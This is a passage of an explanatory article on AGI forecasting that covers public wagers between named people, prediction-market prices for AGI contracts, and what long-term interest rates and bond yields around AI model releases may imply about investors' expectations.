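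Reports of a person's earlier forecasts can also be unreliable. The *Wall Street Journal* profile that included Hassabis's October forecast put his earlier 2026 estimate at three to five years. Free Press Journal notes that other outlets give longer figures, including his January estimate from Davos. A reader who saw only the profile would think he had moved his date by a year or two, but the far end of his range had moved seven years closer.

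## Wagers between named people

A few people who forecast AGI have bet money, on written terms, against someone who disagrees. Most of these bets are about something easier to check than AGI, such as an exam, a medal or a growth rate. The stakes are usually between $500 and $25,000.

### A Turing test by 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The sum is the same either way, so the break-even probability is 50%.

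The test is much harder than fooling someone in a short chat. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rules. Each of three judges spends two hours exchanging typed messages with the computer and two more with each of three humans, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

Kurzweil has held his own side to a high standard. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier version of the test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found it lacking, posted a transcript, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open. In September 2024, two contracts on Manifold, a website where people trade contracts with play money, put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 59% and 55%, according to the site's page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

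### Seven milestones by 2030

Barnett and Besiroglu bet in 2022 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam.
- AI scores above 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.
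- A company trains one model with more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
- A robot reliably unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on at least two of the seven by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger had until 1 January 2030 but risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a better than 75% chance of winning to expect a profit.

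Those odds were less harsh than they look, because the list was long. If each milestone had only a 25% chance of happening, independently of the others, there would be a 56% chance of at least two. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he took it, but taking it was reasonable because at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. After AI did unexpectedly well on MATH, he put his chances of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which gave each an expected value of zero for him.

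Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline, and both paid. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, so Barnett did not think he had formally lost. He conceded because he expected to lose and thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Helm-Burger accepted the money for AI safety research but kept the option of returning it if the milestones were not met.

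By late 2025, AI had met the four milestones on exams, mathematics and programming, but not the dishwasher or Tesla milestones. The training milestone is harder to check because companies rarely publish what a training run cost.

Barnett was also shocked by how poorly he had chosen the milestones. Programs could pass every APPS test case without being correct. He had misjudged human-level driving, since most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still thought he had judged correctly.

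### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023, ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and he expected the same of AI. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) bet Barnett $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams, and Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok if an exam or a grade seems unfair.

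Barnett paid his $500 at the start. If winning returns his stake plus Caplan's $500, he would receive $1,000 in 2029. He could instead have invested his $500 at 5% a year and had about $670 by then, so he needed to be about 67% sure of winning, even though the stakes were equal.

Two months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan writes in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, but friends assured him that it had no new training data. He then gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark of all.

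Caplan admitted that his rule about new technologies had failed, but he did not concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Waiting also suits him financially, since inflation reduces the value of what he would owe. A reader of the original announcement had already pointed out that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint may be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

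### Olympiad gold and research mathematics

By early 2022, Paul Christiano had given an 8% chance (odds of 11.5 to 1 against) that AI would win a gold medal at the IMO by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had given 16% (a little over 5 to 1 against). AI models reached gold standard in July 2025, although they all failed to solve problem 6, usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got perfect scores a year later.

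Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so an onlooker who had trusted the two equally should now put two-thirds of that trust in Yudkowsky. Both had considered a win unlikely, so if no AI had won gold, that would have been only weak evidence about which of them was right, and the same onlooker should have moved only to 52% for Christiano.

In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), the mathematician Daniel Litt warned against reading too much into the medals, because contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He also said it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was not clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released one that he had found with the company's Claude model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician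 just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

Litt already had a bet on research mathematics. In March 2025 he gave Besiroglu 3 to 1 odds that AI would not be able to write outstanding papers on its own by 2030, a bet that breaks even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The papers must be in number theory and match those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI gets no detailed guidance on the mathematics and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides who has won.

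Litt describes the standard slightly differently, as the level of the best few papers of 2025. That would be harder to reach than the level of a typical *Annals* paper. He nevertheless said in February 2026 that he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In April, Manifold traders put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 63%.

The Riemann proof must have raised that chance a great deal, but it does not automatically settle the bet. The proof is in number theory and is far more important than a typical *Annals* paper. However, Alpöge worked with the AI, published code instead of a paper, and may have used more than $100,000 of computing.

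In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor records another bet that depends on Litt's opinion. Michael Druggan will win $1,000 from a user called Ludwig if Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research, and will pay Ludwig $1,000 if Litt says it hasn't.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on 30 December 2024 that comes closer to testing AGI itself. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the deadline:

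- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write engaging biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
- write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction;
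- write Oscar-level screenplays;
- make Nobel-level scientific discoveries;
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. The tasks exclude robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. Ten unconnected systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and it can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it.

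Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, which implies an expected loss of about $16,000.

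Both men have also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only changes where the money goes. If Brundage would have given $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, the bet risks that donation to gain another $2,000, and the 91% figure still holds. If he would not otherwise have donated, the figure means much less. According to the announcement, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's confidence from them.

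At the end of 2025, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but could not do four of the ten tasks. Marcus had correctly predicted that no single system would do more than four by then. AI has improved a lot since, particularly at mathematics. A system that can write 17 million lines of checkable proof has probably come close to passing the proof-translation task, although the agreed test requires it to translate all 20 papers from different fields.

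Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must produce Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays or Nobel-level discoveries. The Riemann proof is his best candidate for a discovery, but the judges would have to count mathematics as science and decide how much Alpöge contributed. A commenter thought that these three tasks verge on superintelligence and that the terms favored Marcus.

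### Growth, jobs and survival

Several bettors have bet on economic results instead of tests. The largest such wager is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which William MacAskill's side wins if American output per person jumps by 15% by the end of 2033. It consists of three bets that the parties agreed to on the social network X within two days in August 2026. MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000 for charity from Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each risk $25,000 to win $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Ho supplied five-sixths of the sceptics' money, so the 20% break-even probability mostly reflects the odds he was willing to accept.

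In 2023, Barnett made a similar bet with Ted Sanders that runs until 2043. Barnett wins if, in a single year, world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* explains that they measured their stakes in shares of a fund that tracks large American companies. Barnett risks what $1,000 invested in the fund would have grown to, and Sanders risks the same for $4,000. This avoids stakes that earn nothing for 20 years, but it changes the odds, because share prices would probably soar in an economic explosion. If they ended up three times as high as they would otherwise, Barnett's break-even probability would fall from 20% to about 8%.

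Caplan agreed to a version with Barnett that covers only world output. In his bet with Holden Karnofsky, Caplan pays $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000, so Karnofsky breaks even if the probability of Caplan having to pay is about 17%. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

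Unusually, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) published their probabilities as well as their odds. Remmelt wins $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays $5,000. A crash requires at least two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre sales fall below $8.5 billion. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, which made his expected gain about $2,500. Marcus gave him about a 4% chance, which made Marcus's own expected gain about $3,800. With less than a month to go, Remmelt is almost certain to lose.

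In 2024, the sceptic Vasco Grilo paid Greg Colbourn €10,000, and Colbourn agreed to pay him €20,000 after 2027 if humanity survives. With a real interest rate of 2%, the simple formula for an up-front bet gives a break-even probability of extinction of about 46%. That figure is a poor guide to Colbourn's own view of 2027, because he says in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he would have preferred five years and made an exception to get the first bet of its kind agreed. Another commenter, who was worried about AI, also offered to bet against him because they did not expect extinction by 2027.

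Grilo also has a $2,000 bet with the superforecaster David Manheim about whether unemployment will rise above 8% by around the middle of 2027. Manheim's stated reasons for taking the bet included short AI timelines and pessimism about American economic policy. A recession unrelated to AI could also win him the bet.

### Small stakes and public reputations

In this table, the believer is the person betting that AI will advance quickly or have dramatic effects:

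| Bet | Believer risks | Sceptic risks | Break-even probability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of seven milestones by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Two of seven milestones by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| As on Caplan's exams by 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% before interest | Open, Barnett strongly favoured |
| *Annals*-level papers by 2030 | 1 share | 3 shares | 25% | Open, Litt expects to lose |
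| Eight of ten tasks by end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| World output up fourfold or halved by 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | Open |
| 15% US growth by end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | Open |

None of these percentages is a probability of AGI. Believers have done well in bets on tests of knowledge and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. The growth bets have years to run, and the sceptics could still win them all even if AI keeps doing well on such tests.

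Most of the stakes are too small to reveal much about anyone's confidence. A sceptic who gives 15% growth by 2033 a 10% chance would stake half their wealth at the odds in MacAskill's bet if they followed Kelly's formula. Even $40,000 is probably far less than half the wealth of an established economist, so caution must have limited the sum.

Many of the bettors care more about reputation than money. Helm-Burger said that the sum would hardly affect how he lived and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility. Marcus and Brundage say they want to contribute to public discussion by making concrete predictions. Reputation can be a strong incentive, but a bettor can also gain it from the attention a bold bet attracts, even if the bet is a bad one.

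### Losing a bet without changing sides

Losing a bet on a milestone may not change a person's view of AGI much. After Barnett conceded, a reader told him he should now accept the argument he had bet against, that AI might become extremely dangerous between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, he said, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had always thought the two were far apart, and the bet tested only exams and other narrow skills.

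Barnett had said the same thing when he made the bet, which makes it less likely to be an excuse. He expected AI to do well on benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy, and he had chosen milestones that people with different views of AGI could all accept. Milestones chosen this way are unlikely to measure what those people disagree about.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Scott Alexander won a bet about image generators. In 2022 a commenter told him that these systems could not understand what a request meant because they had no internal model of the world. The commenter thought that truly solving this would be as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet on it. If the commenter had been right about the difficulty, AGI would already have arrived. More likely, drawing what someone asks for needs much less than general intelligence. People still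 argue about whether the systems understand anything.

Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so if Brundage wins, Marcus will find it harder to say that the tasks never mattered. The agreement is less useful if Brundage loses, because AI that could do only seven of the tasks would still be extraordinary.

### Offers that nobody accepted

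Gary Marcus has repeatedly challenged Elon Musk to bet on AGI. Soon after offering $100,000 in 2022, he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa published a larger offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not take the bet, and Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that this was unsurprising.

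Musk would probably have lost. Taylor rates his prediction "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. But Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast. Even $10 million is a trivial sum to him, and accepting would have given a critic publicity. If he would ignore such a challenge 95% of the time when he believed his forecast and 99% of the time when he didn't, his silence should lower an onlooker's probability that he believed it from 50% to 49%.

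An offer to a famous person who is unlikely to reply is also weak evidence of what the person making it believes, because they can expect never to pay. An offer open to anyone is stronger evidence, because somebody might accept it. Barnett and Besiroglu made such an offer, and it cost them money.

Only two people took that offer, though many readers of the forum where it appeared expected AGI soon. One reader wondered whether people really believed what they said. Barnett thought few people had realised how easy some of the benchmarks were, because he hadn't realised it himself until he looked at the details. A third person had replied to accept and believed the bet had been agreed, but Barnett had taken the reply as a statement of interest and never followed it up.

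The terms also explain some refusals. A person who gave the milestones a 70% chance by 2030 would have been right to turn down the 3-to-1 bet. Caplan's end-of-the-world bet went nine years without a second taker. This is unsurprising because the original terms were worthwhile only for someone who couldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

Some people who bet on near-term AGI have more at stake than the wager. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer offers to risk $1,000 to win $100 from Burja, an analyst, if AGI arrives within five years. These odds imply a credence above 91%. The engineer apologises for the small sum, explaining that they had already given up a well-paid job to work on AI safety. Giving up several years of salary is better evidence of sincerity than risking $1,000, although someone might do so with a credence much lower than 91%.

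In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical of AI, offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would still be basically normal in three years. He avoided the term AGI because, he says, a vague definition lets people "move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). To win, deBoer must be right about every item on a list, including unemployment of no more than 18% and at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force. If there were ten such conditions, each independent and 95% likely to hold, the chance of all ten holding would be only about 60%.

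In Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning had Alexander accepted. A reader of deBoer's blog reports making a simpler bet of this kind with the AI Futures team while it was still accepting such bets. Alexander could decline deBoer's terms without contradicting his own forecasts, because his median date for AGI is 2034, five years after deBoer's deadline.

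## What prediction markets, interest rates and share prices imply

Someone who wants to bet privately on AGI has to find a person who disagrees, settle the terms and trust the other side to pay. On a prediction market, strangers trade standard contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the market holds the money. Someone who thinks a 40-cent contract is overpriced can buy the opposite contract for about 60 cents. News reports usually quote the price as the probability of the event.

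### AGI contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, take real money, while Manifold uses play money. An article in The Information from around December 2025 gave prices from all three. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives slightly later prices. Solflare's undated listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows Kalshi's contract with three deadlines.

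| Market | Event | Date of price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in the following year | About December 2025 | 11–15% |
| Manifold | AGI before 2036 | About December 2025 | About 50% |
| Kalshi | OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | January 2026 | 40% |
| Polymarket | AGI by 2027 | Early 2026 | 9% |
| Kalshi, through Solflare | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Undated | 15% |
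| Kalshi, through Solflare | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | Undated | 26% |
| Kalshi, through Solflare | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Undated | 44% |

Kalshi's January price implies odds of 3 to 2 against. The three prices on Solflare fit a constant chance of about 13% a year from the end of 2026, which would put the median date in late 2030.

Kalshi's traders gave AGI by 2030 twice the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI by 2039, but the two groups were forecasting different events. Under the rules on Solflare, Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline. OpenAI is also the source used to verify the outcome, and nobody tests the system. The contract would therefore pay if OpenAI declared success under a loose definition, but not if Google DeepMind, which Manifold's traders thought most likely to develop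 AGI first, did so and OpenAI did not.

The price of a contract with such a rule may respond only weakly to beliefs about AGI. Suppose OpenAI has a 60% chance of making the announcement by the deadline if AGI exists by then, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A trader who gives AGI a 10% chance should value the contract at 24 cents (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20). A trader who gives AGI a 30% chance, three times as high, should value it at 32 cents, only a third more.

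### Why long-dated prices mislead

Contracts on unlikely, distant events also tend to stay overpriced, because correcting their prices ties up money for years. Suppose a contract with four years to run costs 5 cents, and a trader is sure the true probability is 1%. The trader can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and expect to receive 99 cents on average, a gain of 4.2% over four years, or about 1% a year.

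The trader could earn much more by buying US government bonds. On 19 November 2026, two-year bonds yielded 4.84% and ten-year bonds 5.10%, according to the German financial news article *US-Anleihen* (2026). At 4.9% a year, 95 cents would grow to $1.15 in four years. If the market pays no interest on the stake, selling the overpriced contract beats buying a government bond only if the contract trades above about 18 cents. A contract on an event with a 1% chance could therefore trade at 10 or 15 cents without anyone having a good reason to correct the price.

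The same problem makes prices in the middle of the range harder to interpret. When a contract costs 40 cents and has four years to run, buying it beats holding a government bond only for someone who puts the probability above 48%, and selling it does only for someone who puts it below 27%. The bond is better for everyone in between. People who expect AGI soon may also bid less than their credence because they expect money to be worth less afterward, which pushes the price down.

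Paying interest on the stake removes most of the bias. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it would pay interest on open positions as well as idle cash, and Polymarket began offering a similar reward in 2025 on some long-dated contracts. If a market paid 4% a year, the trader who spent 95 cents would do about as well as with a government bond. An event with a 1% chance could then still trade at 5 cents, but it should not stay at 15 cents.

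Another difficulty is that some traders may already know the answer. The Information reports that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. Employees who know when their company plans to announce something can make the price more accurate, but mostly in the last weeks before the announcement. They know much less about 2029. Outsiders who suspect they are trading against employees may stay away, for the same reason that Erdil should be wary of a stranger offering him 35 cents.

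### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Far more money depends on long-term interest rates than on any AGI contract. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead, so borrowers must offer more interest to persuade anyone to lend.

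The argument rests on a standard formula from economics. With the chance of extinction written separately, it is:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *x*

- *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- *ρ* is impatience, the yearly return people would want for waiting even if they expected to get no richer.
- *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.
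- *g* is the yearly growth in what people consume.
- *x* is the yearly chance of extinction.

If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3% with no risk of extinction. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. If everyone instead knew that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used for an earlier version of the argument, posted online in January 2023.

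Investors are not certain of anything like this, so the useful question is what a mere chance of transformative AI should do. Someone who buys a 30-year bond gets little benefit from it if AI has killed everyone or made them so rich that the repayment hardly matters. To make up for a 3% chance of this each year, the bond has to pay roughly 3 percentage points more a year. The results of the January 2023 model follow this rule closely:

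| Chance of transformative AI | Average yearly chance | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3% | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13% | 13 points |

The model gives almost the same rate for good and bad outcomes. The 45% forecast would imply a rate of 5.8% if transformative AI were certain to be safe and 6.3% if it were certain to cause extinction. Interest rates might therefore show that investors expect an enormous change, but not whether they expect it to be good or bad.

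The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years, but acknowledged that investors might be wrong.

There is some evidence that people behave as the theory requires. Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional forecasts in 89 countries and found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, although several earlier studies had found a weak or negative link. Nobody has measured how extinction risk affects rates, and the closest evidence comes from how individuals act when they expect to live longer or shorter lives. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points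 less likely to finish college.

#### Ways the theory could fail

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable. If AI produced treatments that added decades to life, for example, even very rich people might badly want another dollar to pay for them. Growth would also not raise rates if people cared only about having more than their neighbours and AI made everyone richer together. In both cases, an expectation of extinction would still raise rates.

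Uncertainty lowers interest rates because people save more when they might end up poor. In a simple version of the model, the formula subtracts half of *γ*² times the variance of growth. If *γ* is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 percentage points. If AI made the future much less predictable, the added uncertainty could cancel the effect of a substantial rise in expected growth on interest rates.

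AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich from it. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that predict opposite effects. In one, people race to buy a share of AI's future earnings before AI replaces their own labour, which drives interest rates up. In the other, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, because the gains go to owners of risky assets and the people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off. Low real rates are therefore weaker evidence against AGI than the basic formula suggests, though the boom would have to be very unequal for rates to stay low if investors saw a 50% chance of AGI within five years.

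A different objection accepts the theory but doubts that anyone would act on it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AGI soon cannot get rich by betting on higher rates, because the bet ties up their money until they are either dead or so rich that the profit no longer matters. They would do better to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move the interest rate. A comment on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that no financial analyst earns anything by working out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

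Chow and colleagues had partly answered this. A person who expects AGI soon doesn't have to hold the bet until it arrives, only until other investors start to expect it too. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so a person can borrow bonds, sell them and buy them back later for less. A 3-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%. Paul Christiano had publicly said he was betting against 30-year government bonds in this way. The trade fails if AI goes from unremarkable to world-ending overnight, but most forecasters expect at least some warning. The comment about analysts is harder to answer, since the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance may never become obvious enough to move prices.

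### What real yields have done since 2022

Investors can read real interest rates directly from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is the return above inflation.

| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | −0.6% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| 10 May 2023 | 1.6% |
| 16 July 2026 | 2.91% |
| 23 November 2026 | 3.19% |

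The first and fourth figures come from Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. The last comes from *US-Anleihen* (2026), which puts the ten-year real yield at 2.78%, about a point higher than a year before. Ten-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 2.903% on 19 November, the highest at a ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). The record real yield for ten-year TIPS is 4.41%, from January 2000, more than two decades before ChatGPT was released.

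The May 2023 figure comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which used low interest rates as evidence that AGI was far off. It relied mainly on the one-year real rate, then 1.2%, and called it "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. That was a mistake, because a one-year rate reflects only the coming year. The relevant rate was the 30-year rate, which has since doubled.

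Between the end of 2022 and November 2026, the 30-year real yield rose by 1.6 percentage points. If all of that rise came from a new belief in transformative AI, the rule above gives a yearly chance of about 1.6%. That means about 15% within ten years, or between 5 and 6 to 1 against, and 38% within thirty. The implied chances could be higher if other forces were holding yields down over the same period.

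AI beliefs probably explain only part of the rise. Richter says it began because the Federal Reserve stopped buying TIPS, after having bought up a large share of them. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* points to the government's $40 trillion debt, heavy new borrowing and buyers who have become more sensitive to price. The Federal Reserve has also been raising its interest rate to fight inflation. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* lists faster growth as one of several possible causes.

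AI can also raise interest rates without anyone believing in AGI, because companies that borrow to pay for it compete with the government for lenders' money. Companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, and Mint reports that some of the largest were borrowing to pay for AI. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) finds that data-centre construction is pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing offsets this for now. In March 2026, before most of that year's rise in rates, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in them (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026).

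Anyone who made Chow and colleagues' trade at the end of 2022 was right that rates would rise. A 1.6-point rise would lower the price of the bond fund in their example by roughly 30%, though a short seller would make less than that because they have to pay the bonds' owner the income. The profit would not show that the reason for the trade was correct.

### Bond yields around model releases

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at specific days. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

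Yields fell around model releases, whereas the theory above predicts that they will rise if releases make investors expect AGI sooner. At some maturities the average drop was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall often began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so they rose, although MIT Sloan states in a summary that they fell.

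To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each calendar year as there were releases, and measured how yields moved around them. If releases had no effect, a result as strong as theirs would turn up about 4% of the time using a window of 15 trading days either side of each release, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days either side, it would turn up 13% of the time, so the pooled result is suggestive but not overwhelming.

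Separating good news from disappointments strengthens the result. The median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17 releases. Chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 1% of the time with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one. Removing any single release made little difference, but removing certain sets of two or three could make the result lose statistical significance.

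Investors' reasoning is much less clear. In the simplest model, each release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. The second reading is hard to believe. Investors would have to have started with at least a 2.9% yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or about 26% over ten years, and then cut nearly all of it during three years of rapid progress in AI. The ten-year real yield also rose slightly over roughly the same period, from 1.6% to about 1.8%, so either the drops faded or other news cancelled them.

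Andrews and Farboodi found another reason to doubt that reading. Ordinary bonds and TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone should not affect their relative price. But around the releases, the price of long-dated ordinary bonds rose relative to TIPS.

Other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they get, and their savings push rates down. Or good news about AI may make the government's debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue grows with the economy and much of government spending doesn't. If investors fully priced this in, ordinary yields would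 fall by about 70 basis points. But if investors saw the debt as safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of such falls.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the test to open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones. This might fit an explanation based on who profits from AI, since a freely available model spreads the gains more widely.

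Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the shares of the chip maker Nvidia moved clearly around the releases. The lack of a clear move in Nvidia's shares is some evidence against the idea that the releases carried big news about AI, but the share price is so volatile that a modest effect would be easy to miss. The study gives fairly good evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but their reaction can't be converted into odds on AGI, because either higher or lower hopes for AI could explain the same fall in yields.

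### Why don't people who expect catastrophe short the market?

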